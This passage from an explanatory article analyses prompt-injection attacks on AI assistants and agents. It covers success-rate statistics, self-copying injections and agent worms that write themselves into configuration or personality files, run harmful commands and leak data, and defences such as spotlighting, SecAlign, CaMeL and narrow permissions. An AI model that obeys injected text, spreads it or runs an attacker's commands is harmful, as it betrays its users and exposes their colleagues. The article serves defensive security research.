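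Suppose 100 sessions read the web page, and the model obeys the injected text 2 per cent of the time. If the sessions were independent, about two would obey, with a 13 per cent chance that none did. But the sessions use the same model, so their outcomes may be correlated. In the extreme case, the text has a 2 per cent chance of working in all 100 sessions and a 98 per cent chance of working in none, so the average is still two.

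Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, because their output varies from run to run. If *n* sessions each obey with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance in the number that obey is

Var = *n* *p* (1 − *p*) [ 1 + (*n* − 1) ρ ]

If an injection reaches 100 sessions and has a 2 per cent chance (*p*) of succeeding in each, a correlation of 0.1 between sessions raises the standard deviation of the number of sessions affected from 1.4 to 4.6. A company that has seen no victims so far therefore can't be confident that the next injection will harm only one or two people.

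There is good evidence that one attack text can work on many users of the same model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of injections that spread through files, chose one text for each of four models, then tested it with people, documents and malicious aims that had not been used to develop it. Assistants running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the attacker's aim every time they read a file containing the text, and those running on GPT-5.6 Luna did so 69 per cent of the time.

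The correlation is weaker between models. The self-spreading texts that Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed against Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Mind Viruses* usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, but failed completely on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even on a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same text in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had inconsistent effects depending on which company hosted the model.

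One repair to a shared model can also protect everyone who uses it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, so that the company can fix weaknesses before wider release. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI retrained the model for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas and added other security measures after its automated attacks found a new class of injection.

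Retraining a model to fix a weakness protects even users who have never heard of prompt injection. It doesn't protect people running an old copy of a downloadable model, and it doesn't delete false notes that assistants have already saved. Any weakness that the retraining missed also leaves all users of the new model exposed.

### Does trying again help?

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

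1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An injection that works 2 per cent of the time would then have a 64 per cent chance of working at least once in 50 attempts. A low success rate per attempt can therefore be misleading when an attacker can send the same email every day.

The formula does not hold if the attempts tend to fail for the same reason. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw agents running on five models, making up to three attempts on each target. The last column of this table shows the result of applying the formula to their first-attempt rates.

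| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts, measured | Three independent attempts, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

Retrying helped against every model, but always less than the formula predicts. One reason is that the attacking agent stopped once its target had saved the injection, even if the injection failed at a later stage. Stopping early can't explain the result for GLM-5, which saved the injection in only 64 per cent of trials after up to three attempts.

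A better explanation for GLM-5 is that some versions of the attack were much harder than others. Attacks succeeded 90 per cent of the time when they used a malicious add-on, but only 39 per cent of the time when they used a web page or a direct message. The average of 48 per cent on the first attempt therefore combines easy cases, which need no second attempt, with hard ones, where a second attempt adds little. In the extreme case where an attack always works on half the targets and never on the rest, the success rate stays at 50 per cent however often the attacker tries.

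The same problem makes failed attacks hard to interpret. None of the 6,000 attempts on Fernando Irarrázaval's email assistant succeeded. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. The true chance may be far lower, but the same defence may also have stopped most of the attempts, and a different kind of attack could get past it.

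The formula can also underestimate an attacker who sees the model's replies, because he can improve his later attempts.

### Is it cheaper to attack one person or many?

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) that mass attacks usually pay better. Sending a scam to a million people costs little more than sending it to a thousand, whereas researching each victim costs the same effort every time. In a simplified form, the profits are

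mass attack: *N* *q* *v* − *F*

targeted attack: *n* ( *q*′ *v*′ − *c* )

where *N* and *n* are the numbers of people attacked, *q* and *q*′ are the chances of success, *v* and *v*′ are the takings from each victim, *F* is a one-off cost, and *c* is the cost of researching one person.

A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so he needs a much higher success rate or much richer victims. He also has to identify the rich ones before spending time on them, which is often difficult. Herley argues that most people are not worth targeting.

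Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models make it cheap to tailor attacks to each victim. Ransomware normally encrypts every victim's files and demands payment. A model could instead read each victim's files and choose what to threaten them with. When the researchers gave a model the published emails of the collapsed energy company Enron, it found evidence of an executive's affair, which a blackmailer could have used.

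Using a model to research victims can make many more people profitable to attack individually. Suppose, also with invented figures, that an attack succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time. If the research costs $50 per person, the attacker needs more than $2,000 from each victim to make a profit. If a model does the same research for 50 cents, the attacker needs more than $20.

The one-off cost *F* may be low too. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used an AI agent, supervised by people, to search for a working attack text for each model. Calls to the target model cost $1.71 for GPT-OSS-120B and $198.58 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers stopped their search on Grok 4.6 after $59 without finding a text that met their standard. The full cost was higher, because these amounts exclude the search agent and presumably the supervisors' time. But an attacker who reused the Luna text on 10,000 people would have spent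 about two cents per person on those calls.

Stronger models therefore seem to favour mass attacks, because a text that takes a lot of effort to produce has to reach many people to be worthwhile, while easy research on each target favours tailored attacks. An attacker can combine the two. The texts in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had a fixed part, which made the assistant remember and pass on the message, and a slot for any goal the attacker chose. An attacker could keep the fixed part and have a model fill the slot differently for each of 10,000 recipients.

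Each of those emails would still be a single-user attack, but the campaign would reach as many people as a mass mailing. The distinction between one victim and many still applies to each message, but we can no longer use it to judge how many people the attacker has the resources to target. It still matters for cleanup, because the emails sit in 10,000 separate inboxes.

### From one inbox to many

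An injection that copies itself removes even the need to send the later messages. Brodt and colleagues show where this happens by dividing an attack into seven stages:

1. The attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. A jailbreak gets past the model's limits.
3. The injection makes the model look for useful data and tools.
4. The text persists in a memory or a searchable store.
5. The attacker sends new instructions to the compromised assistant.
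6. The attack moves to other applications, agents or people.
7. The assistant does the intended harm.

Attacks often skip stages. Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated in March 2024, went through five of them. It began with an email to a user whose assistant stored incoming mail in a searchable index. The email's text used role-play to get past the model's limits and stayed in the index. When the assistant later drafted an email, its search could retrieve the stored message, and the model copied the injection into the draft. The recipient's assistant then indexed that email, and the cycle could repeat. The injection could also make assistants leak data or send spam.

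The attacker sent one message to one user, but the sixth stage spread it to people the attacker had never contacted. Brodt and colleagues describe this as a change from one infection per malicious action to many.

In October 2024, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed similar copying among agents that work as a team and message each other directly. This demonstration and Morris II are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues point out that Morris II ran on simplified email assistants in a sandbox and never gained lasting control of the agents themselves.

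Brodt and colleagues examined 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 reached the sixth stage, compared with three of 12 from 2024 and eight of 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that more people are at risk, because the stage also includes movement between applications on one device. The Gemini calendar attack counts because it opened Zoom on the victim's phone, although it didn't spread to anyone else.

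### When an outbreak grows

Whether a self-copying injection spreads widely depends on how many others each infected assistant infects. Epidemiologists call the average the reproduction number:

*R* = *c* × *p*

where *c* is the number of uninfected assistants that an infected one contacts, and *p* is the chance of infecting each. Starting from one infected assistant, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + …

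If *R* is below 1, this sum approaches 1 / (1 − *R*), which is two assistants when *R* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *R* is 2, the total reaches 63 after five rounds and keeps growing until there are no new assistants to infect. An injection therefore keeps spreading only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average, which requires more than 1 / *p* contacts per assistant.

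Papadopoulos and colleagues measured *p* in chains of up to ten hops. At each hop, an infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one. The application then erased their conversations but kept their files. The texts contained instructions to pass the text on and to do things such as advertise a cryptocurrency, run an unknown installation script or delete a user's files.

Agents that saved the injected text in the file that defines their personality infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for agents that saved it in another file. To keep the outbreak going, an infected agent would need to contact about two others in the first case and about six in the second. The application loads the personality file into the system prompt at every start, whereas agents often overlooked or dismissed instructions in other files.

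Other conditions also lowered *p*. Agents with coding tasks often worked on those instead of passing the text on. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the personality file stopped the spread almost completely, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text.

The researchers infected the first agent in each chain by hand, so their figures don't reflect how hard that first infection would be. When they replaced private messages with posts on a simulated social network, their usual method produced no text that spread. Agents trusted posts less than messages, had other posts to attend to, and diluted the text when they reposted it. The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a script that overwrote the agent's personality file, as a conventional virus might.

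They also examined Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading text but no evidence that any had been very successful.

### Worms among always-on agents

Zhang and colleagues had more success with agents that share a chat channel. In their attack, an infected OpenClaw agent gets another agent to add instructions to its own configuration file, which OpenClaw loads at every start. One instruction runs a harmful command, and another makes the agent pass the injection on whenever it replies in a shared channel.

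The researchers ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes and three harmful commands. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the text, ran the command after a restart and passed the injection on. Overall, 63 per cent of trials succeeded. The researchers also ran 90 chains of up to five hops.

| Route | Success rate across models | Average chain length | Success rate per hop |
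|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious add-on from a public marketplace | 82% | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Web page controlled by the attacker | 51% | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Text that each agent repeats in a message | 55% | 3.0 hops | 74% |

The add-on and the web page stayed the same at every hop, but agents gradually weakened the text when they repeated it in their own messages. An order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a colleague. The chain tests apparently used MiniMax-M2.5, the model that complied most often, so chains would probably be shorter on the other models.

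An infected agent doesn't have to harm its own user to spread the injection. Agents running Kimi-K2.5 ran the harmful command in 48 per cent of trials but passed the injection on in 55 per cent. Counting only harmed users would therefore miss some of the agents that spread it.

Zhang and colleagues also projected how an infection would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents if each had five contacts per round. At the 40 per cent success rate for Kimi-K2.5, each infected agent would at first infect two others per round. Eventually, about 95 per cent of the agents would be infected at any given time, even if operators cleaned 5 per cent of infections every round. No such outbreak has taken place. The 95 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumptions that every agent has the same number of contacts and that the success rate never falls, which the trials didn't test.

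*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) showed that a worm can also cross between different agent programs. The injection travelled three hops within each of three programs, and three hops along a chain that crossed between programs. After the first message, it spread without human action because the agents regularly reread their own task files. It worked 100 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both models are old and the results don't include the number of trials.

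### Files that pass between private memories

Agents that share no channel or memory can still infect each other if their users exchange files, so an injection saved in one user's private memory can spread to other users.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested this in 36 simulated groups of three to 12 people. Each person had a separate assistant with a private memory. People asked their assistants to read, write and edit ordinary documents, and some of those documents later went to someone else. The researchers put an injection in one document. An assistant that read the injection was supposed to save the attacker's aim, include that aim in documents it wrote later, and send those documents to an online service run by the attacker. The service added a copy of the full injection to each document and returned it.

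They ran each group twice with each model:

| Model | Assistants that adopted the aim | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

Many of the aims were harmless, such as a false preference for a brand of cola. When the aim threatened security, the share of runs reaching a fourth hop fell to 8 per cent for Luna and 39 per cent for DeepSeek.

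In larger groups of 30 people, an injection that started in three documents reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running on Luna and at least 90 per cent of those on DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. Assistants infected early passed the injection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model, so the outbreaks grew. The average later fell below one as fewer clean assistants remained. These estimates are rough because each model had only 19 to 30 early infections, and a single assistant that infected 19 others raised the figure for Kimi.

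Assistants also varied widely around these averages. More than half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most active fifth caused 69 per cent of the infections. In one run of the simulation, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory wouldn't end such an outbreak, because the assistant could read an infected document again.

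But the attacker's service repaired the injection at every hop, so these results don't show how well assistants can copy an injection unaided. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without the service, the injection infected 21 per cent of assistants, and only 12 per cent of runs reached a third hop. It didn't spread further mainly because infected assistants left it out of many of the documents they wrote, including about two-thirds of those written after the second hop.

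The unaided version may improve, since the researchers did little to develop it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI that injections which copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages had emerged while it was training its models against attacks, though only in simulated tools. An injection that needs no outside service would also be harder to stop, because blocking an assistant's connections to unknown websites would not affect it.

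## Does the best defence depend on the target?

The best defence depends only partly on the target. Training a model to resist injections helps whether they arrive in a clerk's email, a shared memory or a public web page. The target matters more once the model has followed an injected instruction, because it determines who can see the harm, who can stop it and what they have to clean up.

Some defences make a model less likely to follow an attacker's text. Others limit the consequences when the model does follow it, for example by preventing an email assistant from making payments.

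### Marking text that comes from outside

An operator can mark outside text before the model reads it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft, tests three ways to do this. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so that "the invoice is due" becomes "the^invoice^is^due". Encoding converts the whole document into a scheme such as base64, which the model has to decode. In each case, the operator explains the marking in the system prompt and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

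The researchers tested OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 on 1,000 documents containing attacks. A plain warning in the system prompt hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half, and datamarking cut it from roughly 50 per cent to 3.1 per cent when the model was summarising. Encoding cut it to zero, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made so many decoding errors that it became much worse at ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 handled the encoding.

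Ye and colleagues later found that models infer who is speaking largely from a text's style. That may be why datamarking, which changes the whole document and not just its edges, worked better than delimiting.

All the attacks were variations on one crude instruction to reply with a single keyword. The researchers also warned that an attacker who learned which delimiters an operator used could add delimiters of his own.

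### Training models to ignore instructions in data

StruQ and SecAlign are meant to teach the model the difference between instructions and data. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) explains how both defences work and then breaks them.

StruQ reserves special tokens to separate instructions from data. It takes a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and trains it on examples of following legitimate instructions and examples of ignoring instructions in the data section. When the model is in use, a filter deletes the special tokens from outside text so an attacker can't forge a boundary.

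SecAlign uses similar tokens and a similar filter, but it starts with a model that already follows instructions and trains it with DPO on pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer *y*⁺ follows the user's instruction, and the rejected answer *y*⁻ follows the instruction in the data.

Both defences cut the success of known handwritten attacks to nearly zero. Their developers also tried an automated attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which swaps one token at a time in the attacker's text and keeps the swaps that make his desired answer *y* more likely. It searches for the input *x* that minimises

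−Σⱼ log P( *y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁ )

GCG succeeded about 60 per cent of the time against StruQ and almost never against SecAlign, which therefore looked secure.

Pandya and colleagues showed that GCG's failure was weak evidence of SecAlign's strength. GCG decides which swaps to try by using gradients, which estimate how a small change would affect the score, but its search did about as well without them. Their own attack, ASTRA, works on the model's attention, the internal numbers that determine how much each earlier token influences the next. It looks for tokens that shift attention towards the attacker's instruction and away from everything else. ASTRA succeeded 75 per cent of the time against a version of Mistral trained with SecAlign and 57 per cent against a version of Llama 3. It used up to 25 extra tokens, compared with 20 in the original tests, and with more tokens its success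 rate reached 80 per cent.

The attack requires the model's weights and the full text of the prompt, which the researchers admit is often unrealistic. Someone who attacks by email usually has neither. But anyone can download the weights of some models, and an attacker may be able to guess much of a popular application's prompt.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, made the same criticism more broadly in October 2025. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including Spotlighting, StruQ and a successor to SecAlign. They tuned their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker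 who knows how it works.

### How well do current models resist?

Tests of current models usually report how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. One such test, the security firm Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, draws its attacks from public competitions and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The December results for Gemini 4 in this table come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The July results come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rest come from *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor's test of agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

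| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan, December | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan, December | 15 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, July | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, July | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | PromptArmor | 5 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | PromptArmor | 5 | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | PromptArmor | 5 | 7.6% |
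| Claude Fable 5.2 | PromptArmor | 5 | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | PromptArmor | 5 | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | PromptArmor | 5 | 33.3% |

Every row describes attacks on one agent doing one user's task, and none measures what happens to a second user who shares a memory or document index with the first.

Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 five times as often in PromptArmor's test as in Gray Swan's, even though the attacker had a third as many attempts. The attacks and tasks therefore matter at least as much as the number of attempts, and results can be compared only within one test. Even within PromptArmor's test, the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is small and their margins of error are about 4 points, so their order could easily be the reverse. Gemini 4 Carbon was clearly more resistant than Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra's result is only a rough guide to its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

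Weaker models do much worse. Grok 4.5 failed in 91.4 per cent of PromptArmor's cases, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed in 94.3 per cent of Gray Swan's.

OpenAI publishes average success rates for individual attacks, which look lower than rates that accumulate over repeated attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these were 0.05 per cent for direct injections and 3.77 per cent for indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, while the model's 20.0 per cent in Gray Swan's test covers 15 attempts. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 still worked. These tests also measure how a model responds to the attack it is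 given.

A model's resistance also depends on what it is operating. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

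Opus 5 has since done much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the model will meet, the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the attacks' success rate would still be about 2.3 per cent (3 / 129, a standard approximation when there are no successes). Attackers don't choose at random, so even that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

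### Keeping the plan away from the attacker's text

Since some injections will get through, an operator can also restrict what they achieve. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It separates the model that plans a task from the text that an attacker may have written. Suppose a clerk asks her assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice:

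1. A planning model reads only her request and writes a short program. The program finds the invoice email, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs the account number, it gives the email to a different model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The software keeps track of where each value came from. Before it makes the payment, it applies a rule, for instance that the account number must match the company's supplier list.

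The model that writes the steps never reads the email, so an injection there can't add a step that forwards the clerk's inbox. The injection can still make the model that does read the email return the attacker's account number, and then only the rule protects the clerk. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

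Damianakis and Psounis point out that even the strongest guarantees of this kind cover only an agent's sequence of steps and how it moves data. The model is still as easy to confuse as before. If the clerk had asked for a summary of the email, an injection could still have made that summary false.

CaMeL is therefore much better at stopping attackers who want a payment or a stolen file than those who want to put a false claim or a biased recommendation in an answer, as many middleman attackers do. CaMeL also fits awkwardly with a shared memory of worked examples, such as the one the MINJA attack poisoned. If the planning model reads those examples, it reads text that other users have influenced.

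### Narrow permissions and confirmation

Operators can get part of the same protection by giving an assistant less power. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that reads email from strangers could then use only the tools that the operator would give a stranger.

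The rule works well against an outsider who emails one employee. It is less useful in a shared workspace, where the attacker may be a colleague with the same permissions as the victim. It also requires the application to identify who wrote each piece of text, which is difficult once a memory system has merged and reworded several people's messages.

Damianakis and Psounis describe a related working assumption among practitioners that an agent is unsafe if it combines private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, however well its model behaves. An operator can remove whichever of the three the task needs least. For example, an assistant that summarises customers' emails has to read private and untrusted text, but it may never need to load images from outside websites, which is one way to send data out.

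Confirmation leaves the final decision to a person. A box that shows the recipient and amount before a payment gives a clerk a chance to notice the wrong account. It protects her less if she has to approve 50 harmless actions a day and stops reading the boxes. Confirmation doesn't help against an attack that only changes an answer, because there is no action to confirm.

Confirmation can fail completely when users share an assistant's memory. If the application asks whoever is using it to approve each new entry, an attacker approves their own malicious entry, and the colleagues it will affect are never asked. A useful confirmation would have to come from an administrator, or from each colleague before the assistant acts on the entry.

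### Defences for each class

Permissions and model training help in every class, but the remaining work, and who has to do it, differs between classes. This table divides model-level attacks by what the attacker affects, because the fix may be to end a conversation, clean a data store or retrain a model.

| Attack | Who can act | What stops it | What detects it | How it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
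| Single-user | The user, and the operator | Narrow permissions, separate planning, confirmation of payments and messages | Logs of tool calls, the user's list of saved memories | Delete the email and any saved note, then reverse what the assistant did |
| Model-level, in the attacker's own conversation | The operator | Limits outside the model, such as human approval of refunds, and no passwords in the system prompt | Logs of repeated attempts by one account | End the session, cancel the refund, replace leaked passwords |
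| Model-level, in a shared store | The operator | Separate stores and control over who can add entries | A comparison of entries with the sessions that read them | Delete the entry and everything the assistant derived from it, then tell affected users |
| Model-level, in the weights | The provider | Checks on training data and feedback | Tests on the affected topic or with the trigger | Return to a clean version or retrain |
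| Middleman | The provider or operator, the website's host, and the user | A resistant model, narrow permissions, a second source | Web scans, and similar complaints from unconnected users | Block the page, ask its host to remove it, correct answers already given |

The user has the most control in a single-user attack. She can delete the malicious email, disconnect her calendar or refuse a payment herself. If the malicious entry is in a shared store, she may not have permission to see it, let alone delete it. If the problem is in the model's weights, even the operator can do little except switch to another model.

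David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious behaviour, possibly including the model's full input and output. An attacker usually has to refine his attack, so failed tool calls may reveal him early. This should work best when he types into the operator's own chatbot, because the operator's logs contain all his failures. A middleman attacker, or someone who emails a single employee, can practise on his own account with a different company's assistant, so the operator may see only the finished attack.

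### What does ending the session clear?

Starting a new conversation stops an injection that existed only in the old one, such as a customer's attempt to talk a support bot into a refund.

If the assistant has saved a note from a malicious email, the clerk has to delete both the note and the email, because the assistant may save the note again if it rereads the email. If the note is in a shared store, closing her conversation doesn't protect her colleagues, and the operator has to remove the note from the store.

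An operator can block a poisoned web page for its own assistant, but other companies' assistants will keep reading it until the host takes it down. The attacker can also post the same text at a new address, so blocking a page is less effective than deleting an entry from a store the attacker can no longer write to.

If a poisoned batch of feedback changed the weights, the provider may be able to restore the version from before that batch. This is harder if the poisoned text was in the pretraining data, because every later version learned from it. The provider would have to remove the text and train again, or train the behaviour away and test whether it was gone.

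None of these steps undoes what the assistant has already done. A bank may recover the clerk's payment, but nobody can take back a stolen document from the attacker's server.

### What does a test of one session leave out?

A success rate measured in one session fits single-user attacks best, since in these attacks one agent reads a text meant for one person. But it doesn't measure whether an email carrying the attack gets past the spam filter or whether the assistant retrieves it.

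The number of attempts that matters also depends on the target. Someone who wants to rob a particular clerk can write to her repeatedly, so the success rate within 15 attempts matters to him. An attacker who uses a web page usually gets one attempt per reader but may reach many readers. Schneier on Security quotes both rates for Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. If the rates held outside the test, 15 emails to the clerk would have a 2 per cent chance of working on her assistant, and a page that 10,000 assistants read once each would work on about 20 of them. The same model would therefore look safer to the clerk than to the company that serves all 10,000 users.

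Researchers need at least two success rates for an attack on shared memory, one for planting the entry and one for its effect on someone else. Dong and colleagues reported both for MINJA, and the rates differed widely. Researchers measure only the planting if they end the test with the attacker's conversation, and only the effect if they start with the entry already in memory. Neither test measures how many other users will read the entry before the operator finds it, and the estimated number of victims depends heavily on that.

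A benchmark can also miss a change in the weights. If a backdoor responds only to a rare phrase, the model will seem normal on any test that doesn't include that phrase. A high score is also no evidence that future training data will be clean.

For middleman attacks, the result also doesn't show whether the user acts on the answer, and it can make the model look safer than it is. A model can resist every injection and still mislead its user by repeating a false claim from a page that contains no instructions.

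### Does one cause call for one defence?

The best defence might not depend on the target. If prompt injection happens because models don't separate instructions from data, the sensible response is to fix that, which would protect the clerk, her colleagues and strangers on the web. Classifying attacks by target would then be useful for writing incident reports but not for choosing a defence. Recent models give this view some support, since their makers improved resistance without knowing whom attackers would target.

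David C accepts that there is one underlying cause but doubts that anyone can remove it. He argues that detecting injections, marking data and training models to prioritise instructions all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk from a language model.

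He concludes that operators should concentrate on safeguards outside the model, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Damianakis and Psounis report that the field now broadly shares this view, describing prompt injection as containable but not solvable in practice.

The results for Opus 5 and Gemini 4 don't refute him, because a rate of 2 per cent within 15 attempts is still a risk to manage. They make his advice less urgent for low-stakes uses, though. A company may reasonably accept that risk for an assistant that suggests recipes, but not for one that can transfer money.

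His own recommendations don't depend on whom the attacker is targeting. Any operator can narrow permissions and keep logs without knowing which class of attack to expect. The target does affect where the limits should go, because permissions on one user's account don't control who may write to a shared memory, and neither kind of limit prevents a provider from training on poisoned feedback.

Completely separating instructions from data would also not stop some attacks. A malicious member's message in a group chat would still count as an instruction, a model trained on poisoned examples would have no instruction to ignore, and an assistant could still rely on a false web page. Most of these attacks are model-level or middleman attacks, or closely related to them. The separation would therefore most help single users, such as the clerk with a poisoned email in her inbox. Operators would still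 have to decide who may write to a shared memory and which websites their assistants should rely on.
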